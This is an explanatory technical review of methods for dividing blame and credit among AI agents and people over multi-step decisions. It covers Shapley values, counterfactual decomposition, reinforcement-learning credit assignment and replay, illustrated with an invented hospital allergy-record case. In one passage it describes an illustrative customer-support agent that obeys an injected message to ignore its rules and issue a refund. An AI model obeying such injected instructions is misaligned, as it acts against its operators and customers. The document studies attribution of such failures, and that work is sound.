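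Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, examined which fairness conditions the Shapley value meets. They considered teams of agents that act over many steps in a shared Markov decision process, and divided up the shortfall between the team's expected reward and the best it could have achieved. So they were judging policies, rather than finding who caused one particular accident. The Shapley value meets four main conditions:

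- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole shortfall.
- Symmetry: agents that contribute equally receive equal blame.
- Invariance: an agent that never makes a difference receives none.
- Contribution monotonicity: an agent's blame depends only on what it adds to each possible group, and never falls when those amounts rise.

It is the only method that meets efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity together. It fails a condition called *rationality*, under which no group should receive more blame than the loss it could have prevented by itself. In the second case in the table, for example, the agent gets 1/2, although correcting its entry would have prevented nothing.

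### Better behaviour, more blame

The Shapley value can also penalize an agent for improving. In an example from the 2021 paper, two agents each choose action 0, 1 or 2. If both choose 0, the team earns nothing. If one chooses 2 and the other chooses 0 or 2, the team earns the maximum of 2. Any other pair earns 0.9.

At first both agents choose action 0, so the shortfall is 2. Either could have fixed it alone by choosing action 2, so each gets a blame of 1. If the first agent switches to action 1, the team earns 0.9 whatever the second agent does. The shortfall drops to 1.1, but the second agent can no longer reduce it, so its blame falls to 0 and the first agent's rises from 1 to 1.1.

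Similarly, an update could make patients safer but increase the blame on the hospital's supplier. If the agent's errors became rarer but too plausible for any nurse to spot, the nurse would no longer share the blame for them, and the supplier's blame might rise.

Changing the formula can't fully solve this, because Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no method can satisfy efficiency, symmetry and invariance while also guaranteeing that an agent's blame never rises when it improves the team's result. One alternative is to blame each agent for whatever it could have gained by changing only its own behaviour. This gives the right incentive, but in the example it would initially blame each agent for 2, so their combined blame would be twice the total shortfall. It can also blame nobody, as it did in a simulation with four agents, where everyone scored 0 when at least two had to change their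 behaviour to improve the result.

The researchers propose a compromise called *average participation*. For every possible group of agents, it splits the loss the group could have prevented equally among the members who ever make a difference, then averages the results over all the groups. In the example, the first agent's blame falls from 1 to about 0.73 when that agent improves. But the method leaves about a third of the remaining shortfall unassigned, and it guarantees the right incentive only when the set of agents who can make a difference stays the same.

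All these methods require knowledge of each agent's policy. After the April update, the hospital may only be able to estimate the January policy. In the simulations, Shapley values calculated from a best estimate usually gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. A more cautious version gives each agent the lowest blame consistent with any plausible policy. This never over-blames anyone, but it assigns less blame overall as the uncertainty grows, and the researchers warn that too little blame encourages bad behaviour. It might also encourage a supplier not to keep the old model, because uncertainty about the model's policy could reduce the supplier's blame.

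Another objection is that these scores depend only on results. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a collision between two drivers, both driving below the speed limit. One ignores a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash by driving differently. The other obeys every rule but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. The law-abiding driver gets more blame when scored by consequences. The researchers think their methods complement judging people by rules and duties, and conclude that no single method is best.

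### Accidents that nobody could fully prevent

Sometimes the harm might have happened even if everyone had done their best. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) deals with this by dividing only the avoidable part of the risk. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow. The first car has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop if it brakes, and the second has a 0.6 chance. They crash unless at least one stops. Neither brakes, so they crash.

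To find how much each car contributed, Mu and Najib fix the behaviour of one group of cars and assume that any others do their best to prevent the crash. The probability of a crash is then:

- 1 if neither car brakes.
- 0.6 if the first car doesn't brake and the second does.
- 0.2 if the second car doesn't brake and the first does.
- 0.12 if both brake, which is 0.2 × 0.6.

The first car's failure to brake adds 0.48 to the risk if the second car brakes (0.6 − 0.12) and 0.8 if it doesn't (1 − 0.2). The average, 0.64, is the first car's Shapley value. The second car's is 0.24. The two values add up to 0.88, and neither car is responsible for the remaining 0.12 because that risk would remain even if both had braked.

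The same numbers would apply to two people who each skip a check on a false allergy entry, if one check misses 20% of errors and the other misses 60%. The person with the better check gets 0.64, which is reasonable because that person had the better chance of saving the patient. But a hospital would then get less blame for skipping a poor check than for skipping a good one, which gives it a weak incentive to improve its checks. The assumption that everyone else would have done their best is also generous. A nurse with 200 entries to sign might have missed the error even while looking for it.

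Like the 2021 work, this approach scores strategies. Mu and Najib also extend it to agents that choose strategies by trading off reward against the responsibility they would bear.

### How an early action reaches the outcome

The scores described so far divide a harm among several actions. One can also divide up the effect of a single early action. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) separate the part of the effect that occurs through the later choices of people and AI systems from the part that occurs through the environment.

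In one example, an AI system recommends treatments for a simulated intensive care patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. At step 10, the clinician accepts a recommendation of mechanical ventilation, and the treatment later fails. What would have happened if the clinician had instead given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure?

1. Infer the noise from the recorded run, change the treatment at step 10, and recompute everything that follows. The patient now has a 0.82 chance of successful treatment. The recorded chance was 0, because the treatment failed, so the total effect is 0.82.
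2. Restore the original treatment at step 10, but have the clinician and the AI system act from then on as they would have acted after the change. The chance of success is about 0.374. This part of the effect runs through their later choices.
3. Subtract 0.374 from 0.82. The remaining 0.446 runs through the patient's condition.

Later choices account for 45.6% of the effect and the patient's condition for 54.4%. If the second part is measured directly, by changing the treatment while everyone repeats their recorded actions, the two parts don't always add up to the total, because the choices and the patient's condition interact.

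The researchers then use the Shapley value to divide the part of the effect that passes through later choices. They recompute the run with only the AI system responding to the change, then with only the clinician responding. The AI system's responses account for 26.5% of the total effect and the clinician's later responses for 19.1%. The researchers suggest that a clinician might be expected to foresee how a treatment affects a patient, but not how an unfamiliar version of an AI system will respond. On that view, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for the choice at step 10.

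They divide the environmental part among points in time, according to how much knowing the chance events at each point would reduce uncertainty about the effect. In the example, nearly all of it goes to step 13. This method finds the moment most informative about the effect, which isn't quite the same as the moment when the damage happened.

To test the method more widely, the researchers generated 600 failed runs and found 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. The Shapley shares always added up to the combined effect, whereas the sum of the effect through the clinician alone and the effect through the AI system alone could differ from it by up to 95%. When the researchers increased the clinician's trust in the AI system, less of the effect ran through the clinician, and with complete trust none did.

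That last result limits the method's use in assigning blame. The method attributes no effect to the choices of a clinician who accepts every recommendation, because those choices do not respond to anything. A nurse who signs every entry without looking, whether it is right or wrong, would likewise get a share of 0 in the effect of the agent's error, even though a proper check would have stopped the error.

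The January agent is more like the planner in another of their experiments, a language model that told two software agents which objects to carry across a grid. When the researchers changed one of the planner's instructions, the change affected the outcome only through the response of the agent that received the instruction, because the planner could not move anything itself. An error in an allergy record also does no harm until somebody acts on it. The January agent's supplier might argue that nobody could have predicted in January what a different model would do in September. This argument is weak if the later model did what any prescriber would do with a record that lists no allergy.

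The decomposition also relies on an untestable assumption about how noise affects the outcome. Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated the sepsis tests with five other versions of that assumption and reached similar conclusions. But they had simulators, and a hospital would need a model of how its own staff respond.

### Blame for bringing harm forward

*Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) proposes measuring blame by time. In its example, Albert can camp at a safe site for a reward of 10, or at an easier but unsafe site for a reward of 20, where his campfire will burn down the forest. If he camps at the safe site, a pyromaniac will burn the forest down anyway. The fire reduces his reward by 100, so he ends up with −90 at the safe site and −80 at the unsafe one. A system trained only to maximise reward would therefore choose to start the fire. The probability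 that the forest burns doesn't help assign blame, because it is 1 in both cases.

Herlau first uses the Halpern-Pearl definition to find the actual causes of the fire, then asks how far the agent's action hastened each of those causes. The tentative formula, leaving aside a setting for how cautious the estimates are, is:

blame = 1 − (expected time until the event after this action) / (expected time after the action that delays it most)

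If an action makes an event happen after 2 steps instead of 10, the blame is 0.8. The agent's penalty depends on its highest score for any one cause. Herlau adds that acting well between a catastrophic action and its effect should not reduce an agent's blame for that action. In a toy version of the camping problem, an agent trained along these lines learned to avoid causing the fire.

The formula applies to the causes and not directly to the harm, which can change the result. Suppose another false record would have led to the same allergic reaction in October, nine months after the agent's error instead of eight. The formula gives 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11, when applied to the injury, but 1 when applied to the false entry, which the agent would never have made if it had read the documents correctly. A score of 0.11 seems too lenient for a mistake that did injure someone, though a month's delay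 might have given staff another chance to notice it.

### Does it matter who came last?

The degree of responsibility and the Shapley value don't depend directly on the actual order of events, but people's judgements often do. *Temporal Order and the Perceived Mutability of Events* (Miller and Gunasegaram, 1990) describes two people who each toss a coin and win a prize only if the coins match. The first tosses heads, the second tosses tails, and they win nothing. The Shapley value would divide this loss equally, but most participants expected the second person to feel more guilt and to receive more blame from the first. People seem to treat the earlier toss as settled and imagine changing the later one.

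Henne and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Thinking and Recency Effects in Causal Judgment*, found that this preference for later events can reverse. People tended to pick a later event as the cause when the outcome needed several events, but an earlier one when any of them would have been enough. If those findings carry over to the hospital, people would blame the September staff more than the January agent when both errors were necessary. They would lean towards blaming the agent, whose error came first, if the surgery's false report had arrived in June and either record would have been enough. The Shapley value of each error is 1/2 in both cases.

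## How reinforcement learning credits actions for delayed results

People sometimes blame the later event and sometimes the earlier one, but the standard methods of reinforcement learning are designed to give most of the credit or blame for a result to the actions just before it, because those are usually more likely to have produced it. In the hospital case, these methods would assign most of the blame to the staff who gave the penicillin in September, and hardly any to the agent that made the false entry in January.

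### Return, value and advantage

After each action, a learning agent receives a number called a *reward*, which in a long task is often zero until the end. The *return* from step t is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G(t) = R(t) + γR(t+1) + γ²R(t+2) + …

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a result 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and one 500 steps away keeps about 0.7%. An injury scored as −100 would count for only about −0.7 toward the return for an action 500 steps earlier.

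Discounting helps the standard calculation converge because, as Pignatelli and colleagues explain, each round leaves at most the discount factor γ times the previous error. But discounting makes little sense as a measure of harm, because an injury in September is as bad for the patient as one in January. Designers can set γ to 1 in tasks that end, although the agent must still work out which early action mattered.

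The *value* of a state, V(s), is the average return from that state if the agent follows its usual policy. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the average return if it first takes action a and then follows that policy. The difference between them is the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose a safe outcome earns a reward of 1 and an injury earns 0, with no discounting. The value of a state is then the chance of a safe outcome. If that chance is 0.95 before the agent fills in the allergy field and 0.60 after a false entry, the false entry has an advantage of −0.35. Training makes actions more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

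### Passing a late result backwards

The agent has to estimate these values from experience. The simplest method waits until the run ends and credits every action with the return that followed it. Over enough runs, these returns average out to the right values, but each one also reflects luck and the effects of every later action. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) likens this method to the fallacy *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this".

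*Temporal-difference learning* updates its estimates after every step instead, by comparing the new situation with what the agent expected:

δ(t) = R(t) + γV(S(t+1)) − V(S(t))

If things are going better than expected, the surprise, δ, is positive and the agent raises its estimate for the old state. Suppose a task has 100 steps, only the last earns a reward, and all the estimates start at zero. On the first run, only the estimate for the last state changes. On the second, the estimate for the state before it changes too, because the state it leads to no longer has an estimate of zero. The information moves back one step per run, so it takes about 100 runs to reach the first decision. Correcting a wrong estimate can take much longer. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues proved in *RUDDER* (2018) that the number of updates this requires grows exponentially with the delay.

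*Eligibility traces* let a result reach many earlier states in a single run. The agent gives each state it visits a trace of 1, then multiplies that trace by γλ at every step, where λ is another setting between 0 and 1. Each surprise updates every visited state in proportion to its trace. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.9, a trace falls to about 0.01 after 40 steps. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) points out that such methods use time as their only measure of relevance.

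The fading matters less once the estimates are good. If the agent has learned that false allergy entries are dangerous, the estimated value falls in January, so blame doesn't have to be carried back from September. But this works only if the agent can tell a dangerous state from a safe one. From January to September, a false "no penicillin allergy" looks exactly like a true one, so an estimate based on the record alone is the same whether or not the patient is allergic. The September injury would then lower the estimated value of every record with that entry, not just the false one.

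### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers published three influential answers to long delays. RUDDER removes the delay by replacing the final reward with smaller rewards along the way. The ideal reward for a step is the change in action value since the step before:

new reward at step t = Q(s(t), a(t)) − Q(s(t−1), a(t−1))

In practice, a neural network with memory reads the run and predicts the final return at each step. The change in its prediction becomes the reward for that step. If the prediction falls from 0.95 to 0.60 at the false entry, the agent immediately receives a reward of −0.35.

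In the main test of long delays, an agent on a grid could run away from a bomb, collecting small rewards as it went, or first go to the bomb and try to defuse it. Approaching the bomb brought a small penalty at each step, but visiting it gave the agent a 50% chance of 1,000 points at the end. RUDDER learned to visit the bomb faster than every other method at every delay tested, and its lead over a temporal-difference method with traces grew exponentially with the delay. The benefit was smaller on 52 Atari games, where RUDDER learned faster than a standard method on 32 and more slowly on 20.

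The prediction network can also credit the wrong step. By September, the chart includes a penicillin order and the patient's reaction, so a network could predict the bad outcome from those alone, without using the January entry. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem "explaining away". They reduce it by giving the network the changes between consecutive steps. They acknowledge that their method can still create spurious rewards and has trouble with very long sequences.

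### Looking back from the outcome

Hindsight credit assignment starts from the outcome and works out how much likelier it makes each earlier action. Let π be the probability that the agent takes an action in a given state, and h the probability that it took that action, given the return that followed. The action's contribution to that return is:

(1 − π/h) × return

If the outcome provides no evidence about the action, h equals π and the contribution is zero, however recent the action was.

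Suppose the January agent makes a false entry for 2% of allergic patients and, as in the earlier invented example, the chance of injury is 0.5 with a false entry and 0.2 with a correct one. Then about 4.9% of the injured patients had false entries, and the factor 1 − π/h is about 0.59. This is just below 0.6, the lowest possible probability that the injury would not have happened without the error, because the formula compares the error with the agent's usual behaviour, which includes some errors, rather than with a correct entry. If the agent made the error for half of its patients, the factor would fall to 0.3.

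Harutyunyan and colleagues also have a version that looks back from later states instead of the return. They tested both versions on a task in which the first choice leads to a reward or a penalty, but the states in between all look the same. A temporal-difference method couldn't learn the task. Waiting for the full return worked until they added random rewards at the intermediate steps. The version based on later states performed best with this noise. The version based on the return did about as badly as waiting for the full return, because it also had to learn the pattern of the noise. The tasks were only a few steps long, so they tested hidden consequences more than long delays.

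### Taking luck out of the comparison

Mesnard and colleagues aim to separate skill from luck. In their example, Alice plays football badly but wins because her new teammate Megan turns out to be excellent. Ordinary training would reinforce Alice's mistakes, because she won when her chances before the match looked only even. But anyone who knew how good Megan was should have expected a win anyway, so Alice's play deserves almost no credit.

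Their counterfactual credit assignment builds this into the advantage:

advantage = G(t) − V(X(t), Φ(t))

Here X is what the agent knew at the time and Φ is a summary of what happened in the run, including events after the action. The summary must not contain any information about the action. In the hospital case, it could include the infection the patient caught in September, which had nothing to do with the allergy entry. It could not include the penicillin order, because the false entry made that order more likely. A supplier who blamed the injury on bad luck because a doctor happened to prescribe penicillin would be wrongly treating the order as unrelated to the false entry.

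In the main experiment, an agent could pick up a key for no reward, then collect ten apples, then open a door for a reward of 1 if it had the key. In the harder version, the apples were worth either 1 or 10 each, at random in each run, so the total could vary by 90 points for reasons unrelated to the key. A standard method needed about 3 billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time, while the counterfactual method learned quickly and consistently. In a simpler task, relaxing the rule that keeps the action out of the summary sharply reduced performance, because the agent then treated the effects of its own actions as chance.

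*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) tested these methods on a task with two branches. On one, the last action determined the reward, and on the other the reward was a coin toss. None of the methods credited both the first and last actions correctly. The paper's own method replays a run with different actions and the same random events where possible, then divides the effect using Shapley values. It learned best on a noisy 100-step version of the task, but several older methods did at least as well without the noise.

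### What language-model training uses now

Most training of language-model agents assigns credit more crudely than any of these methods. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, as "rapidly becoming the standard". The agent attempts the same task several times, and GRPO scores each run against the others:

score = (run's reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

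If six of eight runs earn 1 and two earn 0, each success scores about 0.58 and each failure about −1.73. Every action in a run receives that run's score, so in a failed run, opening the right letter and misreading it both get −1.73. *ProCAP* (2026) points out that if all the runs end the same way, they all score zero and the agent learns nothing from the outcome.

This can still work over many runs, because good actions should appear more often in successful ones. But agents now take dozens of actions per task, so the signal about each action is weak. The signal also depends on how well the reward measures success. If training rewarded the January agent for a completed and signed form, a run with a false entry would count as a success, and training would make the error more likely.

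Much recent research tries to credit individual steps. GiGPO (2025) adds a comparison between actions taken from the same state in different runs. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that these comparisons are unreliable when few runs pass through the same state. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) branches runs into trees to compare sibling branches. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole run with credit for each step, and uses the probability the model gave its own response to set the mixture.

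*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, including newer versions of all three older ideas. Some use a language model to predict how a run would have gone with a different action. Zhang regards the resulting credit as relative to that model's judgement, unless researchers check it by restoring the original situation and trying the alternative.

That check is often impossible, since an agent can't unsend an email. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, avoid it by comparing the probability that a trained model gives an action with the probability from a reference model, usually an earlier version:

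advantage = β × log(probability after training / probability before)

Here β is a constant that controls how far training could move the model. The paper proves that this formula gives the exact advantage if training has reached its optimum, and uses it to find the step at which a group of agents went wrong. But the formula scores an action by what training rewarded, so a false entry could score well if the agent was trained to get forms signed.

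An ordinary log also cannot always show whether an action helped. In an example adapted from one of Zhang's proofs, an agent phones the GP surgery in half of its runs, for a reason that the log leaves out, and every run succeeds. Phoning helps on average if the runs with a call would have failed without it, but does harm on average if instead a call would have ruined the runs without one. The logs would be identical in both cases.

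### Responsibility shares from falls in value

Values can also be used to divide responsibility within a single failed run. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define the *prefix value*, V(h(t)), as the probability that a run still ends well if it continues from its history up to step t. They measured it by restarting coding agents partway through their runs. The fall at each step, and that step's *responsibility share*, are:

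fall(t) = V(h(t−1)) − V(h(t))

share(t) = fall(t) / V(h(0))

When we add up the falls, every value except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

total fall = V(h(0)) − V(h(T))

The final value V(h(T)) is 0 in a failed run, so the falls add up to the initial chance of success and the shares add up to 1.

Suppose the patient's chance of a safe outcome in the hospital case changes as follows:

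| Point in the case | Chance of a safe outcome | Fall | Responsibility share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the entry | 0.95 | – | – |
| After the wrong entry | 0.60 | 0.35 | 37% |
| After the sign-off | 0.40 | 0.20 | 21% |
| After the proposal | 0.10 | 0.30 | 32% |
| After the administration | 0 | 0.10 | 11% |

The falls add up to 0.95, and the percentages add up to 101 because of rounding. The wrong entry has the largest share even though the patient was still more likely than not to be safe afterwards. The staff who gave the drug have the smallest share because the patient's chance of staying safe was already small by then. Responsibility shares depend on the actual order of events, unlike the Shapley value, which gave the entry, the missed check and the proposal a third each.

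Each fall is the surprise from temporal-difference learning with the sign reversed, so it can include bad luck. Suppose the patient's infection in September had already reduced the chance from 0.40 to 0.25 before the second model proposed anything. The infection and the proposal would then each have a share of about 16%. Someone who measured the chance only before the sign-off and after the proposal would attribute both falls to the people and software involved. If the April update left the chance unchanged, its share would be zero.

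Shares can also be negative. If a pharmacist had queried the record in August and raised the chance from 0.40 to 0.60, the query's share would be −21%. The proposal would then have reduced the chance by 0.50 instead of 0.30, so its share would rise from 32% to 53%. The shares would still add up to 100%, but the second model would look worse because the pharmacist had been careful.

### Why credit is not blame

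Using these shares to assign blame is a problem because an advantage compares an action with the agent's own average. If the January agent recorded "no penicillin allergy" for every allergic patient, the chance of a safe outcome would already be 0.60 before it wrote anything. The entry would not lower that chance, so the shares would be 0% for the agent, 33% for the sign-off, 50% for the proposal and 17% for the administration. An agent that always made the error would therefore get no blame, while one that rarely made it would get 37%.

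As in the decomposition of effects described earlier, a nurse who signed every entry unread would have a share of zero. The 20-point fall would move to the incorrect entry, because an error is more dangerous when nobody will check it. Shen and colleagues have a good reason to measure an agent against itself, because they want to know when to restart it. They treat a task that the agent almost never completes as doomed from the start, but a patient injured by such an agent would be unlikely to accept that there was no failure to locate.

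One remedy is to compare the action with what a competent agent would have done. Li and colleagues allow for different baselines, but their results show that credit depends heavily on which one is chosen. In one task, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and walk to a goal. Nearly every step deserved similar credit when the baseline was random behaviour, but the steps after the door deserved almost none when the baseline was an agent that already knew how to walk to the goal but ignored walls. In the hospital case, someone would have to decide how reliable a records agent, or a nurse with 200 entries to sign, ought to be, because training data can show only how they usually behave.

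Even if an agent eventually learns to record allergies correctly, that isn't evidence that its training divided credit fairly or blamed the right step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that dividing a run's return differently among its steps leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as the total stays the same. Even giving every step an equal share would preserve it, but that might make learning much slower, so engineers can have good practical reasons to prefer one division over another.

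Training can also tolerate mistakes that would be serious in a single case. If an algorithm penalises a good action after an unlucky run, other runs can correct the error, but the patient's injury happened only once. Mesnard and colleagues note that ordinary action values concern what would happen if the agent acted in a certain way, not what would have happened in a particular run. Working out what would have happened to this patient would require a structural causal model, with the untestable assumptions described earlier.

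A bad result may not reflect a bad decision. Zhang distinguishes decision errors, in which the agent had enough information and chose poorly, from information gaps, in which no available action could have supplied what was missing. A sensible attempt to gather information can also end badly. Most current methods of assigning credit don't separate these cases. The January agent had the source documents, so its mistake looks like a decision error. The September model had a signed record with no allergy on it, and it faced an information gap only if it could neither query the record nor ask the patient. If it could have done either, an engineer might reasonably penalise its proposal of penicillin in training so that later versions ask first, even if the proposal was acceptable practice at the time.

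## Re-running a failed run with one step changed

A developer can sometimes restore an agent to its exact state just before a step, change what happens there, and let the agent carry on to the end to see whether the result is different. Researchers call this *replay*. Agents behave partly at random, so one re-run shows very little. The developer therefore repeats the experiment many times and compares the outcomes with the original one, or with re-runs in which nothing changed.

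In *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) rank replay as stronger evidence of a step's contribution than tracing which information later steps used. Tracing can show that the September model read the January entry, but not that a different entry would have led to a different proposal.

### What the developer can change

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Shah thinks blaming the refund call would be a mistake, even though it does the damage, because it merely carried out a decision from the step before.

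Shah's software treats a run as a structural causal model. The state before each step consists of the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and all the messages so far. A developer can change five things, shown here with examples from the hospital case:

- The choice: the January agent decides again from the same state, under the same policy.
- The action: the developer makes it write "allergic to penicillin".
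- The observation: the agent receives a clear copy of the allergy letter instead of a blurred scan.
- The context: the developer deletes a misleading note from the agent's message history.
- The policy: the April model takes over from that step.

Shah's method of attribution redraws the choice: it has the agent decide again without telling it what to do. This tests how much the outcome depended on how that one decision happened to turn out. If the January agent usually records allergies correctly, redrawing the false entry will usually produce a correct one, and the patient will usually be safe.

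### The point of commitment

Redrawing a step also redraws everything after it. Suppose the January agent chose a date format before it read the allergy letter. If a developer redraws the date format, the agent also reads the letter again and may well get it right. The outcome then improves, even though the date format had nothing to do with the injury. So an early, irrelevant step can appear to have a large effect.

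Shah proposes looking for the *point of commitment*, the latest step at which redrawing the choice would still measurably change the outcome. In practice, this is the last step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. The date format can't be the point of commitment, because redrawing the later allergy entry might also help. In a simulated three-step run where only the middle step mattered, this rule correctly identified that step.

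The word "measurably" matters because distinguishing a small effect from zero takes many re-runs. A developer who can do only a few may place the point of commitment too early.

When two errors were both needed to cause the harm, redrawing one step at a time also counts some of that harm twice. For those cases, Shah estimates each step's Shapley value. The software keeps some steps as they were, redraws the others, measures the chance of a bad outcome, and repeats this for different groups of steps.

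Shah tested this on a simulated failure that required errors at both of two steps, plus a third step that made no difference. The reported figures correspond to a 0.3 chance of an error at each of the two steps. The chance of failure is then:

- 1 if both errors stay in place.
- 0.3 if one error stays and the software redraws the other step.
- 0.09 if it redraws both, which is 0.3 × 0.3.

Keeping one error adds 0.21 to the risk of failure if the other step is redrawn (0.3 − 0.09) and 0.7 if the other error stays (1 − 0.3). The average is 0.455 for each step, or 0.91 in total. The remaining 0.09 is the chance that a fresh run would have failed anyway. Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the third, with a total of 0.909. Redrawing one step at a time would give 0.91 for the earlier step, because that redraws both, and 0.7 for the later one, for a total of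 1.61, which is far more than the harm to be explained.

### Keeping the original randomness

Another way to keep later steps from obscuring the effect of the changed step is to let the agent respond to the change but reuse the random draws from the original run. This applies the earlier calculation with fixed noise terms to a running program.

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time, and usually draws each one at random from a list of probabilities. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem this causes for re-runs. In its example, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue, then adds that blue is the colour of the sea. Suppose "blue" is changed to "purple" and the model writes the rest again. With fresh randomness, it might thank the user for asking, but it might have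 done that after "blue" too, so the new ending doesn't show the effect of changing the colour. With the original randomness, it adds that purple is the colour of lavender.

Restarting the random number generator from the same seed isn't enough, because the model now starts partway through its answer and the random numbers line up with the wrong tokens. Chatzi and colleagues save the generator's state at every token and reuse it. They choose tokens by the Gumbel-max method, which is an untestable assumption when the noise comes from a patient, but which engineers can build into a language model's software so that the model does work that way. If nobody saved the noise, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives an algorithm for inferring values that fit the text, but the answer then depends on the Gumbel-max assumption again.

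### Mahale's four-step chain

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, compares fresh and original randomness on a chain of four steps, which is short enough to work through by hand. Each step produces a 0 or a 1:

- Step 0 is a coin toss that affects nothing.
- Step 1 is a coin toss that stands for retrieving a document.
- Step 2 is another coin toss that affects nothing.
- Step 3 is a tool call. It copies the result of step 1 with probability 0.9 and does the opposite with probability 0.1.

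The outcome depends equally on the retrieval and the tool call:

outcome = 0.5 × retrieval + 0.5 × tool call

In the run under investigation, the steps came out as 0, 1, 1, 1, so the outcome was 1, which we can think of as the full harm. A step's score is the average outcome after redrawing that step, minus the actual outcome.

With fresh randomness, redrawing step 0 also redraws the retrieval and the tool call. Each is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average outcome is 0.5 and the score is −0.50. Redrawing the retrieval gives the same score. Redrawing step 2 leaves the retrieval at 1, and the tool call copies it 90% of the time. The average outcome is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.95, and the score is −0.05. Redrawing the tool call also gives a score of −0.05.

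So an irrelevant coin toss gets the same score as the retrieval that mattered. Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain, so no cut-off score could separate the two.

With the original randomness, redrawing step 0 changes no later step, because none of them depends on it. Its score is 0, and so is step 2's. Redrawing the retrieval gives 1 half the time, and the outcome is then 1. The other half of the time it gives 0, the tool call copies the 0 just as it copied the 1 in the original run, and the outcome is 0. The average outcome is 0.5, and the retrieval's score is −0.50.

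| Step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, original randomness | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2: irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

### Total, direct and mediated effects

The *total effect* of a step includes everything that follows from changing it. The *direct effect* is what remains if every later step repeats its original action. In Mahale's chain, we redraw the retrieval but hold the tool call at 1. The outcome is then 1 or 0.5 with equal probability, which averages 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The *mediated effect* is the part that works by changing what later steps do:

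mediated effect = total effect (original randomness) − direct effect

For the retrieval, this is −0.50 − (−0.25), or −0.25, so half its influence went through the tool call. The decomposition by Triantafyllou and colleagues described earlier also gives −0.25 on Mahale's chain, because the effects along the two paths add up. The false allergy entry does no harm until somebody acts on it, so its direct effect on the patient is 0 and all its influence is mediated.

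Holding later actions fixed can produce situations that would rarely occur. For example, when the redrawn retrieval is 0, the tool call would be 1 only one time in ten. Mahale therefore recommends treating the mediated effect in such cases as a bound, not an exact figure.

The percentage of a step's influence that was mediated can also mislead, because the direct and mediated effects can have opposite signs. In Mahale's example, a retrieved document supports approving a request but also prompts a later check to raise a flag. If the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, the total is +0.30 and the mediated "share" is 133%. Mahale had planned to rank steps by this share in an experiment, but noticed the problem before collecting any data.

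### When a step that matters scores zero

Keeping the original randomness ensures that an irrelevant step scores exactly 0. But a score of 0 doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant.

Suppose the retrieval comes out as 1 and the tool call does the opposite, which happens on one run in ten. The outcome is 0.5. If we redraw the retrieval and get 0, the same randomness makes the tool call do the opposite again and choose 1. The two steps have swapped values, but the outcome is still 0.5, so the retrieval's total effect is exactly 0. The retrieval still affects the outcome directly, since changing it while holding the tool call fixed gives an effect of 0.25 in size. Using fresh randomness doesn't reveal this effect either, because the average outcome is also 0.5.

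In Mahale's 20,000 simulated runs, the tool call did the opposite 9.7% of the time. More re-runs can't fix the problem, because two real effects cancel out exactly. In this chain, that happens only when the retrieval and the tool call have equal weight, which Mahale chose as the worst case for the method. Nobody knows how often something similar happens in real systems, and it can't be estimated from a single failed run. An investigator should at least calculate the direct effect before clearing a step that scores 0.

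### Where the outcome became fixed, or which action made the difference

Mahale ran Shah's rule on 60 simulated runs of the chain, and the point of commitment was the tool call every time. With the original randomness, the retrieval had the largest total effect in 52 runs, so the two methods gave different results in those runs. By the formulas, the tool call must have done the opposite of the retrieval in the other eight. The retrieval then scores 0 and the tool call scores 0.45 in absolute value, so both methods select the tool call.

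Neither method is wrong, because they find different things. Shah's rule finds the step where the outcome was settled, which on this chain was the tool call, since it could still have changed the outcome. Holding the randomness fixed finds the action that made the most difference, which was usually the retrieval, because the tool call mostly did what the retrieval led it to do.

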